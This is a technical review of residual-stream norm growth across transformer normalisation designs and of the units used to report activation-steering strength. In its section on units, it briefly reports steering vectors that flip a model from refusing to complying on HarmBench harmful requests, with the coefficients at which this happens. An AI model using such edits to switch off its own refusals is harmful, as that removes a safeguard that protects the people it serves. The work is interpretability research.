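To limit this growth, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised copy at layer l by 1/√l before the sublayer receives it. In a 130-million-parameter model, it kept the final layer's variance to about 25, compared with 175 under ordinary pre-norm, so the norm was about 2.6 times smaller. With this scaling, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a training loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69 after 20 billion tokens. Starting with smaller weights didn't have the same effect on variance, because training still increased it.

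### What training does under each design

Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters under three designs and measured the residual stream on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Under pre-norm, the variance grew linearly across layers before training, as the square-root baseline predicts, but the growth became exponential as training went on. Under post-norm, the variance stayed roughly constant across layers throughout training, and under peri-norm its growth stayed much closer to linear.

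The peri-norm result follows from its construction, since each normalised output adds a roughly constant amount of variance, β:

Var(hₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(hₗ) + β

This assumes that β is the same at every layer, but training changes the gains of the output normalisation. Srivastava and Kanan found that these gains grow almost steadily with depth in the MLPs of Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B. Peri-norm prevents an unusually large output from entering the stream at full length, but it doesn't stop later layers from writing longer vectors.

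The residual stream norm in Gemma 2 2B grows 4.7-fold from the first layer to the last, close to the 5.1-fold growth that 26 equal, independent layer updates would give. A constant growth rate of about 6% per layer would give the same total, so the total is not enough to tell which description is right. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm grows 136-fold, while equal, independent updates would give only 5.7-fold growth.

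The peri-norm models also trained best, with an average loss of 3.18, compared with 3.29 for pre-norm and 5.38 for post-norm. The post-norm models trained so poorly that they provide little evidence about how a good post-norm model uses its layers. Their constant variance is a more reliable result because the design enforces it.

### Growth as a code for depth

Srivastava and Kanan interpret the gains as a learned code for depth and reject the idea that norm growth is a defect. They base this interpretation on the gains before the MLPs, which change in direction as well as size from layer to layer. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates of these gains follow nearly the same rising curve, and the rest produce most of the change in direction.

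The LayerRoPE method makes this pattern explicit. It replaces the separate gains with one shared vector, which it rotates and multiplies by a power of the layer's position, (l + 1)ᵝ. It does this for both what each sublayer receives and what it writes, with exponents learned in training. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the multiplier on what a sublayer received fell with depth, while the multiplier on what it wrote grew 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. The final stream had 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm stream, or twice the norm. With LayerRoPE added to a peri-norm model, the variance was 94 times as large, so the norm was nearly 10 times as large.

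These models' results suggest that a large residual stream norm is not harmful in itself. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every size in the main comparison, and it reached the loss of the largest pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. At a fixed narrow width, it kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers, while peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

Both LayerNorm Scaling and LayerRoPE beat ordinary pre-norm, and both make the input to late sublayers smaller. But one reduces the residual stream's norm and the other increases it, so the norm itself is unlikely to be why ordinary pre-norm does worse. Even the shared effect on inputs is uncertain, because the learned gains largely undid the fixed factor in a 24-layer model trained with LayerNorm Scaling. That factor falls to about 0.2 at the last layer, but before attention the combined multiplier never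 fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value.

The evidence that widening does no harm is stronger than the evidence for a depth code. Srivastava and Kanan found no clear pattern in the MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B, nor in the attention gains of the pre-norm models. Yet the norm of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grows substantially, so growth doesn't require orderly gains. The gains could also change smoothly because neighbouring layers need inputs of similar size. Each layer already has its own weights, so it has no obvious need for a depth label. Some of LayerRoPE's benefit is also unrelated to size. In a small peri-norm model, rotating the gains without rescaling them lowered the loss from 3.072 to 3.053, while the full method lowered it to 3.025.

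### Designs that hold the norm down

Some developers now control the length of the stream directly. The company Reflection built Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and explains its design in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam uses peri-norm, which the report calls SandwichNorm, and also divides the running sum by the square root of the number of updates:

hₙ = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / √n

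This is the square-root baseline turned into a correction. If the updates are independent and equally long, the norm stays constant. In practice, one can compute the new stream from the previous one:

hₙ = √((n − 1)/n) · hₙ₋₁ + uₙ/√n

The first factor shrinks everything already in the stream. The factors multiply over successive steps, so a vector added after sublayer m has √(m/n) of its original length by sublayer n. Beam has 52 layers, or 104 sublayers, so a vector added after the 26th sublayer would be half as long by the end. The factor shrinks the rest of the old stream equally and doesn't change its direction, so later normalisation layers output the same vectors as they would without the correction. The correction reduces the growth of the norm but doesn't give early content a larger share of the stream.

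The norm isn't perfectly constant across layers in Beam either. Reflection initialized the output gains at a low value and observed that norms in the early layers can be quite small.

Sun and colleagues had tried scaling the stream after each addition, and training failed, probably because of how the factors combine. If the whole stream shrinks by 1/√l at every layer, the factors multiply to about 1/22,000 over 12 layers, and early content almost disappears. Beam's factors shrink the first update only about tenfold over 104 sublayers.

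Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in *Attention Residuals* (2026), replaces the running sum altogether. The motivation is what the team calls dilution, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains as the shrinking share of any one layer's output as the stream grows. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the replacement in a compact form:

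aₗ = w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here aₗ is the input to layer l before normalisation, v₀ is the embedding, and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer computes its own weights w for each token, which are positive and add up to 1. The input is therefore a weighted average, which cannot be longer than the longest vector in it. Adding layers doesn't lengthen it unless they produce longer outputs. The Kimi Team reports bounded magnitudes in its experiments, which included a model with 48 billion parameters.

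Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a lower-memory version groups layers into blocks and averages over the sums of the blocks. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has eight sublayers per block. Outputs still accumulate inside a block, and eight independent outputs of equal length would give a sum about 2.8 times as long as one of them.

### Which models need separate treatment

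Most current language models use pre-norm, so a rule for editing activations can reasonably start with that design. The rule should use measured norms, since neither the design nor the depth determines the growth rate. The table shows the effect of adding a vector of fixed length under each design.

| Design | Examples | What determines the norm | Consequence for an added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
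| Pre-norm | GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen3, Pythia | updates whose length training leaves free | its relative size can differ greatly between layers |
| Peri-norm | Gemma 2, GLM-4 | updates whose length the output gains control | its relative size also varies, often less |
| Output only | OLMo 2 | updates whose length the output gains control | its effect also depends on the length of the stream that the sublayer receives |
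| Post-norm | the original transformer, BERT-Large | a reset after every addition | its relative size is similar at every layer, apart from the gains |
| Rescaled sum | Beam | a fixed correction for depth | its relative size varies less between layers, and its own length shrinks afterwards |
| Attention Residuals | AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | a weighted average of earlier outputs | its later weight depends on the layer and the token |

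OLMo 2 has its own row because Srivastava and Kanan agree with Raschka's description of it. If they are right, giving edits at two layers the same relative size is not enough to make them equivalent, because the sublayers also receive residual streams with different norms.

With Attention Residuals, a researcher must also specify which vector the edit changes. Adding v to one layer's input affects later layers only through that layer's output, while adding v to a stored output makes it available to every later layer, and each layer weights it differently.

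## Comparing steering coefficients across layers and models

A coefficient of 5 means little without the length of the steering vector and the norm of the stream that receives it. Relative strength combines the three:

η = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Raj computes the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's norm, using the typical norm at each layer, and keeps the sign of α where the direction of steering matters. Raj also rescales the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer. A given α then adds the same length for every behaviour at that layer, but α still isn't comparable between layers.

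### How far an edit turns the stream

A sublayer in a pre-norm model receives only the stream's direction, so the angle through which an edit turns the stream is a natural measure of its size. Let c be the cosine of the angle between h and v before the edit, and let v̂ be the vector of length 1 that points along v. The stream's component along v̂ is c‖h‖. Adding αv raises it by α‖v‖, which is η‖h‖:

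(h + αv) · v̂ = ‖h‖(c + η)

The edit also changes the norm:

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²‖v‖² = ‖h‖²(1 + 2cη + η²)

Dividing the new component by the new norm gives the cosine after the edit:

c′ = (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

The original norm cancels, so two edits with the same c and η rotate the residual stream by the same angle, even if its norm differs between them. The formula also holds for negative coefficients, which make η negative.

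If the vector starts at right angles to the stream, c is 0 and the stream turns by an angle of arctan η. For a vector of length 50 and a stream of norm 100, η is 0.5, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.45, and the stream turns by about 27°. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by a factor of 4.88 between layers 5 and 41. If the stream's norm grows by the same factor, to 488, the same vector has an η of about 0.10 and turns the stream by only 6°. The vector would need a length of 244 to turn it by 27°.

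How much a fixed coefficient's effect weakens across layers depends on the model. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* analyses, the norm grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B. A vector that turned the stream by 27° at the first of these layers would turn it by about 7° at the last in GPT-2 small and 18° in Gemma.

Increasing the steering coefficient has a diminishing effect on the stream's direction. When the steering vector is orthogonal to the stream (c = 0), relative strengths (η) of 1, 2 and 4 turn the stream by 45°, 63° and 76°, and no coefficient is large enough to turn it by 90°. The norm grows to 1.4, 2.2 and 4.1 times its original value. The effect also depends on the starting angle, and activations that already point toward the concept turn less. At η = 0.5, the stream turns by about 23° if c was 0.3 and by about 29° if c was −0.3.

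Published measurements fit this geometry closely. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports edits along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. Coefficients of −500, −1,000 and −1,500 on one feature raised the stream's norm to 1.17, 1.57 and 2.07 times its usual value. If the direction was at right angles to the stream, these figures imply relative strengths of 0.61, 1.21 and 1.81, which are evenly spaced like the coefficients. They also imply cosines of 0.85, 0.64 and 0.48 between the edited and original streams, close to the measured values of 0.85, 0.64 and 0.49.

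The raw coefficients don't show how disruptive these edits were. When the experimenters added three features together at +500, the relative strength was about 1.2, and the target words appeared in 89% of completions to unrelated control prompts, compared with 3% without steering. At +1,000, the relative strength was about 2.3, and an automatic check flagged every completion as degenerate.

### Three units for the same edit

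Steering papers report the steering strength as a raw coefficient, a fraction of the residual stream's norm, or a fraction of the distance between the mean activations of two classes of text.

Raw coefficients are ambiguous even within one layer, because some researchers multiply a vector of length 1 and others multiply the difference in means without rescaling it. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares vectors that switch a model between refusing and complying, and reports steering strengths in both forms. On Tülu-3-8B, the unnormalised vectors had lengths between 2.8 and 5.9, and the model's response to the typical prompt from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, flipped at coefficients between 0.82 and 2.46. When every vector was rescaled to length 1, the coefficients were much closer together. Without rescaling, a longer vector looks more efficient, although its direction may be no better.

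Differences between models can be larger still. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the useful coefficients were 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. The paper attributes this mainly to Llama and Gemma sparse autoencoders storing directions of different lengths. But its formula divides each direction by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient. If the formula is correct, a coefficient of 200 adds a vector of length 200 in either model, so the stored lengths can't explain the difference. The residual stream norms are a likelier explanation, since Gupta and Shenk measured much larger norms in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama-3.1-8B, especially in the early layers.

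Fractions of the norm avoid both problems. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, add

α‖h‖v̂

at each token they steer, so α is the relative strength itself. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their reason is that a fraction of the norm "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". This is true of the geometry, at least when the starting angles match. Whether the same turn has the same effect on behaviour is a separate question.

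The class gap has a different advantage, which is that it relates the edit to a difference the model itself produces. If v is an unnormalised difference-in-means vector, a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two means. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) uses a similar unit to change a model's output language, finding a direction at each layer that separates activations for two languages and defining α = 1 as the average distance between the languages along it. In Qwen 3.5-2B, moving activations at layer 18 by twice that distance cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 0.3%.

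Srivastav also reports relative strength, because the same α produced edits of very different relative size across layers and models. Srivastav then compares directions found by principal component analysis, which looks for high variance, with directions found by contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means method. The raw vectors had very different lengths, so Srivastav made the comparison fairer by using edits of equal relative size. Principal component analysis switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 11.2% and 25.2% for contrastive activation addition.

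*CorrSteer* (2025) applies a similar idea to sparse-autoencoder features, setting each coefficient to the feature's mean activation on examples where the model succeeded at the task. This keeps the edit near a value the feature takes in normal use, but the coefficient is measured from zero rather than from the mean of a contrasting class.

### Steering vectors also get longer

A raw coefficient is less misleading when v is an unnormalised difference-in-means vector from the layer being edited. If later sublayers keep adding to the difference between two classes, the vector gets longer with depth, as the residual stream does. A coefficient of 1 then adds a longer vector at a later layer, which partly offsets the growth in the stream's norm.

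Suppose that the norm grows from 100 to 488 while the gap grows from 14 to 50. A coefficient of 1 then has a relative strength of 0.14 at the early layer and 0.10 at the late one. Adding a vector of length 14 at both layers would instead reduce the relative strength from 0.14 to 0.03. Scaling the vector with the gap keeps the relative strength constant only if the gap grows exactly as fast as the norm. If the gap grows faster, the relative strength increases.

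There is little direct evidence on this growth. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) took difference-in-means vectors from layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text. Across those layers, the stream's mean norm ranged from about 244 to 391 and the vectors' lengths from 33 to 59. If both minimums come from one layer and both maximums from another, the norm grew 1.6-fold and the vector 1.8-fold, so a vector added with a coefficient of 1 would have a length of about 0.14 or 0.15 times the norm at both layers. But three layers are too few to establish a rule for the whole model.

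In Srivastav's plots for Granite-4.1-8B, where α is in units of the language gap, strong edits became much larger relative to the stream in the later layers. The gap must have grown faster than the norm there, which suggests that the correction is too strong. Language may be a special case, since the last layers have to produce words in a particular language.

The correction doesn't apply to unit vectors or to sparse-autoencoder directions of fixed length. It also fails when someone takes a vector from one layer and adds it at another.

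### Fixed coefficients on Gemma 2 2B

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) steered with directions that don't lengthen in this way. They trained a small network to choose one sparse-autoencoder feature at each generated token, then added that feature's direction to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B with a fixed coefficient. On MMLU, steering at later layers generally gave better results, and large coefficients did the most damage in early layers.

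They attribute this to norm growth, which is plausible given the size of the effect. If a feature's direction has length 1, a coefficient of 50 adds a vector of length 50. With the norms that Gupta and Shenk measured, its relative strength would be about 0.56 after the first layer and 0.12 after the last, turning the residual stream vector by 29° and 7°. But early edits also pass through more sublayers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

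At layer 24, the choice of coefficient seemed to matter little. The model scored 52.1% on MMLU without steering.

| Coefficient | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53.2% |
| 25 | 54.8% |
| 50 | 55.4% |
| 75 | 54.1% |
| 100 | 52.3% |

Most of the gain from steering had little to do with knowledge. The unsteered model often failed to output one of the four answer letters, and restricting it to valid letters raised its accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 55.6% for steering in the same test. The sweep therefore mainly measures how well each coefficient corrects the answer format, although Cho and colleagues take the narrow range as a sign that the coefficient is robust.

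The same experiments also tested a coefficient that varied in proportion to each token's norm, but only on a network that had learned to choose features with a fixed coefficient. Accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell to 41.4%, compared with 55.7% for the fixed coefficient and 54.6% without steering. On HarmBench, the refusal rate fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Two other variable schemes did about as badly. Cho and colleagues attribute these results to the mismatch with training, and this explanation seems right. A fair test of norm fractions would require a network trained with norm-scaled coefficients.

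The size of the drop is odd in any case, because Dalili and colleagues found that norms within a single layer of this model usually vary by only 5% to 13% of their mean. Scaling by the norm should therefore barely change the coefficient from token to token, unless norms vary much more in generated text. The average coefficient may also have changed.

### An audit of 17 models

A poor choice of units can contribute to a false conclusion about models as well as layers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, by Wu, Zhao and Chen, audits 17 models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its main experiment tests whether larger models are easier to steer. For a concept such as Paris, they computed a difference-in-means vector from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences, then added it while the model read neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is".

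They began with a deliberately simple procedure, using the raw vector with one raw coefficient at one fixed layer, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the concept word as the next token. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this effect grew steadily with size. The one systematic study of model size that they cite found the opposite trend. The steering literature does not claim that steerability emerges in larger models, although the Qwen3 results alone could have been reported as evidence for it.

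Across the models, the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's norm, so adding it at right angles to the stream would turn the stream by about 7° in one model and 15° in another. This fraction didn't rise steadily with model size, so it can't by itself explain an effect that rose steadily.

Wu and colleagues report that any one of three corrections removes the trend:

- expressing strength as a fraction of the norm
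- measuring the gain for the target concept against a control concept, such as Paris against Tokyo
- choosing the layer and strength on some concepts and testing them on others.

To separate these factors, they kept the second correction in place and tried every combination of the other two. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend. Even raw units at a fixed layer gave a slope of only +0.22 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.62. So the original trend depended on both the raw units and the cruder measure of success.

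This test doesn't fully support the claim about "any one" correction. All four combinations used the better measure, so they show that changing the measure is enough, but not that changing only the units would be enough. An interval that barely includes zero is also weak evidence that a trend has disappeared.

The main analysis, which used all three corrections and 24 concepts, has the same limitation. Steering worked at every model size, with effects of 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 from the smallest model to the largest and no obvious pattern. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate rise remains possible, and estimate that ruling one out would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

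When strength was measured as a fraction of the norm, the effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then fell as the edit damaged the model's predictions in general. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so comparing models at the same fraction of the norm can still favour one over another.

Using a fixed layer caused a larger distortion. Wu and colleagues counted a concept as passing if its vector favoured the target, the control vector reversed the effect, and random vectors did neither. At two-thirds depth and a relative strength of 1, the pass rates for the five Qwen3 models were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, which looks like a decline with size. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Both sets of results expressed strength as a fraction of the norm, so using the correct unit didn't prevent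 the misleading result.

All five models did best near 0.8 of their depth, but the search covered only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the true optimum could lie later. Effects were also strongest in late layers in a separate sweep of four models that extended to 0.9. That sweep used a single relative strength of 1, though the best strength may differ between layers.

### The case against norm fractions

Zhou considered scaling by the norm and rejected it. Zhou used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. The model was too reluctant to call a building unsafe, and Zhou tried to correct this with a fear vector computed from frightening and neutral scenes that contained no damaged buildings. The norms were 244 to 391, while the gaps between frightening and neutral scenes were 33 to 59, so a strength of 1 in norm units would have added a vector about seven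 times as long as the gap. Zhou expected this to produce broken text and used the gap as the unit instead.

Even a strength of 1, or one full gap, was too much for the emotion-recognition task that Zhou used for calibration, reducing balanced accuracy (the average over the four emotion classes) from 61% to 34%. Half a gap was usable in either direction. On the buildings task, adding half a gap raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model identified from 27% to 76%, and subtracting it reduced the share to zero. A random vector of the same length had no significant effect.

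Half a gap was about 7% of the norm, or a turn of roughly 4°. Xenos and colleagues test no strength between 0 and 10%, and the smallest non-zero strength in the 17-model audit is 25%, so both grids would have missed the setting that worked here. This is a good argument for including small values, but not against measuring strength in norms, because an edit of 0.07 norms is the same as an edit of half a gap.

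A stronger objection is that turning the stream by the same angle can have different effects. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* makes this point about its own method. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) contains a probable example. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, where steering produced incoherent text across the whole range of coefficients. The paper attributes the incoherence to the higher norm, which it says made each coefficient about 2.5 times as forceful. But that implies that the method multiplies its coefficients by the norm. If so, the added vectors grew by the same factor as the stream, and the later layer was less tolerant of edits of the same relative size.

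Massive activations cause a different problem, because they can inflate the norm through coordinates unrelated to the behaviour. For example, if a token's stream consists of a fixed component of length 300, the same for every text, and a component of length 40 that carries information about the current text, its norm is about 303. An edit of 20% of the norm adds a vector of length 61, one and a half times as long as the text-specific component. The whole stream turns by only 11°, but if the added vector lies outside the coordinates with massive activations, it can overwhelm the information about the text.

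Scaling by the mean norm over tokens can be worse. In the earlier example of a 20-token prompt, the mean norm was 16.5, although every token but the first had a norm of 1. Adding a vector with 10% of that mean norm to the ordinary tokens would give a relative strength of 1.65 and turn the stream by 59° instead of the intended 6°. Using the median norm avoids this mistake. Scaling by each token's own norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, also avoids it, but a token with massive activations then receives an enormous vector. They steer during generation, so the first token of the prompt should not be affected.

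### Problems with the class gap

Massive activations don't affect the gap between class means when those coordinates have the same values in both classes, because subtraction removes them. But the gap's length also depends on how consistently the differences between paired examples point in the same direction. Suppose two pairs each give a difference of length 10. If the differences point the same way, their mean also has length 10. If they are 120° apart, their mean has length 5, even though each difference still has length 10.

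*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observed this cancellation. The differences between paired examples had similar lengths across datasets, but the resulting steering vectors did not. In the datasets where steering worked worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean. One "gap" is therefore a smaller step for an inconsistent behaviour than for a consistent one. If a vector fails at a coefficient of 1, it may point in the wrong direction or may just be too short.

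Measuring steering strength in gaps doesn't equalise effects on behaviour either. In Zhou's experiments, half a gap was the right strength for a fear vector, but a sadness vector made the model answer "sadness" almost every time at every positive strength, from half a gap upwards. In *Genesis Steering*, typical prompts switched between refusal and compliance only at about 0.7 to 2.5 gaps.

### Which unit to use

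The coefficient α multiplies the steering vector v, while η = α‖v‖/‖h‖ measures the size of the added vector relative to the residual stream's norm. Readers can convert between α and η if a paper reports ‖v‖ and ‖h‖.

| Question | Unit to use |
|---|---|
| How can someone else reproduce the edit? | the raw coefficient, with the vector's length, the layer and the tokens edited |
| How far does the edit turn the stream at different layers or in different models? | the fraction of the norm, with the starting cosine if it is far from zero |
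| Does one direction work better than another, or than a random one? | the fraction of the norm, matched between the directions |
| Is the edit larger than the differences the model normally produces? | the fraction of the class gap |
| Do two edits change behaviour equally? | none of these; measure the behaviour |

Norm fractions are the best default for comparing layers. They remove the known difference in scale and don't depend on how consistent the training examples are. The class gap is a useful check on the range of strengths. If the gap is a seventh of the norm, as it was for Zhou, a search that begins at 25% of the norm starts at almost twice the gap and may miss the useful settings.

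The effect of steering can rise and then fall as strength increases, so comparing two layers at a single strength can favour either one. Suppose that one layer responds best at 5% of the norm and another at 20%. Even if both layers are equally effective at their best, a test at 5% favours the first and a test at 20% favours the second. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths at each layer, including small ones, and measure damage to the text. Raj's procedure, which varies the coefficient and picks the feasible setting that changes the behaviour most, is a reasonable example to follow.

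## What later layers do to an added vector

Relative strength describes an edit at the layer where it is made. Dozens of sublayers may follow, and they determine much of the edit's final effect on the text.

### Two routes to the output

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write a steered model's output scores as

y(α) = Norm(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

Here h is the stream at the edited layer, W is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token, and R(α) collects what the later layers add. They describe R(α) as the part of the steering effect that αv doesn't capture. In their proof, however, it is the sum of all later updates, including those the model would have made anyway. The edit therefore changes the final stream by

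αv + (R(α) − R(0))

The first term is the direct effect of the vector itself, which stays at full length along the skip path because each sublayer's output is simply added to the stream. The second term is the mediated effect, the change the vector causes in what later sublayers add.

Norm growth affects the direct and indirect routes differently. Suppose the norm is 100 at some layer and grows by 5% per layer, reaching about 432 after 30 layers. A vector of length 5 added at the start still has length 5 at the end, which is 1.2% of the final norm. Adding it 30 layers later would make the same direct contribution, provided that the final norm is the same. But the vector's length is 5% of the norm at the first sublayer after the early edit and falls to 1.2% over the 30 layers, whereas after the late edit it starts at 1.2%.

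No single measure of a vector's size makes edits at different layers equal on both routes. Equal raw lengths match the vectors' direct contributions but not their relative strengths. Matching the relative strength of 5% at the later layer would take a vector of length 21.6, whose direct contribution would be more than four times as large as the earlier vector's.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the direct route, using steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer had no later sublayers to pass through, and it mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt produced about 75% of the vector's gain.

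The vector at the second-to-last layer worked better than the one at the last layer. Adding it after the final layer instead of before it, which left only its direct effect on the output, lowered accuracy to about the level of the last-layer vector. Adding it between the final layer's attention and MLP sublayers preserved more than half of its gain, so the MLP accounted for much of the effect that passed through the final layer.

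### Dilution and the layer horizon

This shrinking share is the dilution that Attention Residuals was designed to avoid. Papers on architecture usually treat it as a problem for the late layers, as the curse-of-depth theory does. *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues that these layers have to learn outputs with ever larger norms to keep up with the residual stream, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports norms up to 120 times those of its alternative design. A steering vector added early can't grow to match, so its share of the stream shrinks however the late layers produce the growth.

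If the outputs of much earlier layers matter little, a model should work without them. An informal experiment tested this on GPT-2 XL by giving each sublayer only the outputs of the most recent layers. The model's effective layer horizon would be the smallest number of recent layers that leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. With the fewest layers, the loss was nearly 9. It fell smoothly towards the normal value of 3.14 as more layers were included, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, seemed too shallow to have such a horizon.

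The design of the test produces part of the smooth curve, which suggests that outputs gradually lose importance with age. A horizon of 25 layers has no effect on the first 25 layers of the model, because they have no older outputs to lose. The loss would therefore fall with longer horizons even if outputs of every age were equally important. One remedy is to test horizons of up to 20 layers and restrict only the layers after the 20th, but this gives no information about the earlier layers.

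The deleted part of the stream was also large. At 4.5% growth per layer, everything written more than 10 layers ago has a combined length of about 64% of the current norm, and everything older than 25 layers about 33%. A high loss at a horizon of 10 is therefore unsurprising. By the same arithmetic, a steering vector in GPT-2 XL keeps nearly two-thirds of its original share of the norm after 10 layers, so dilution alone shouldn't make an edit vanish quickly.

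### Very large coefficients

The formula for the steered scores has a simple limit. Normalisation keeps the input to every later sublayer within a fixed range, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound and eventually dominates the sum:

y(α) → Norm(v) Wᵀ as α → ∞

For large negative coefficients, −v replaces v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the output then no longer depends on the prompt. It depends on the edited layer only through the choice of v. The output approaches this limit only when the added vector is long compared with the final residual stream, which can require a relative strength far above 1 at an early layer.

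They tested 12 concepts, such as joy and evil, on 11 models with up to 8 billion parameters. As they increased the coefficient, the probabilities of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell, while a few tokens kept rising until they dominated. Their simplified model, which has no normalisation or later layers, explains this by competition between tokens:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α M(z))

Here p(z) is the original probability of token z, and M(z) measures how strongly the steering examples favour it. Suppose "happy" has a probability of 1% and M = 1, "joyful" has 0.1% and M = 2, and all other tokens have M = 0. "Happy" rises to about 14% at α = 3.4, then falls below 1% by α = 7 as "joyful" takes most of the probability. A response that rises and then falls is therefore not evidence that later layers resist the edit.

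The other curves mostly had the predicted shapes. The share of sampled texts that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, usually followed an S-shaped curve. One curve that dipped had a false early peak because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and a more precise judging prompt largely removed the peak. The loss on ordinary web text rose roughly with the square of the coefficient when the coefficient was small, whether positive or negative. It levelled off for large coefficients, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

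The fit was worse at early layers, where the tokens that dominated at large coefficients were less often related to the concept. This may be because the output at large coefficients depends on how v itself translates into tokens, and a direction that represents joy at layer 3 may not point toward the word "joy" at the output. An early edit may need the mediated route to have its intended effect, but a very large coefficient overwhelms that route.

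*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a 2025 comparison of steering methods. Stronger steering at later layers made the concept more common, but at earlier layers the concept became more common and then less common as steering strength increased.

### Edits that fade and edits that last

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. They trained linear probes, which are regressions on the residual stream, to predict the ratings, and used the probes' directions as steering vectors. Adding a happiness vector at layer 8 changed the probe readings for only a few layers and left the ratings the same. Adding vectors at layers 7 to 14 produced a change that lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers correct the edit.

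Dilution is probably too slow to explain this by itself. At Llama-3.1-8B's average growth rate of about 17% per layer, a vector's share would halve in four or five layers. Each layer also had its own probe, measuring a different direction, so the original vector could remain in the stream without later probes detecting it. Results from Lawson, Farnik and colleagues give some support to this possibility. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the streams of every layer and expected its features to stay active once they had appeared, but for a given token, individual features were often active at only one layer.

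The comparison also changed the total amount added, because eight layers received a vector instead of one. Adding a vector eight times as long at a single layer would have been a useful control. Bigelow and colleagues found that difference-in-means vectors did work at a single layer. They rescaled the probe directions to length 1, but their formula for the difference in means has no such step, so length may explain some of the contrast. A probe direction can also predict a rating well even if later layers don't use it.

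Other single-layer edits are still detectable many layers later. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), an edit at layer 16 produced a smooth response in sparse-autoencoder activations at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. The coefficient that brought those activations closest to a reference dataset was similar at all four layers. The later layers therefore didn't completely erase the edit, though the skip path alone could have carried enough of the vector to produce this response.

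Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a more direct test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish, with vectors built from the outputs of a few attention heads. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had written in response. If those layers had already converted the vector into another representation of the task, the steering effect would have survived the subtraction.

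Subtracting the added vector at an early layer removed its effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect remained only when Shih and colleagues waited to subtract the vector until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The effect therefore depended on the vector until deep in the network, which is evidence against later layers quickly erasing the vector or quickly converting it into another form. Adding the vector only after the last layer had almost no effect, which suggests that it worked mostly through the computations of later layers. Shih and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive because a numerical check in the same experiment failed.

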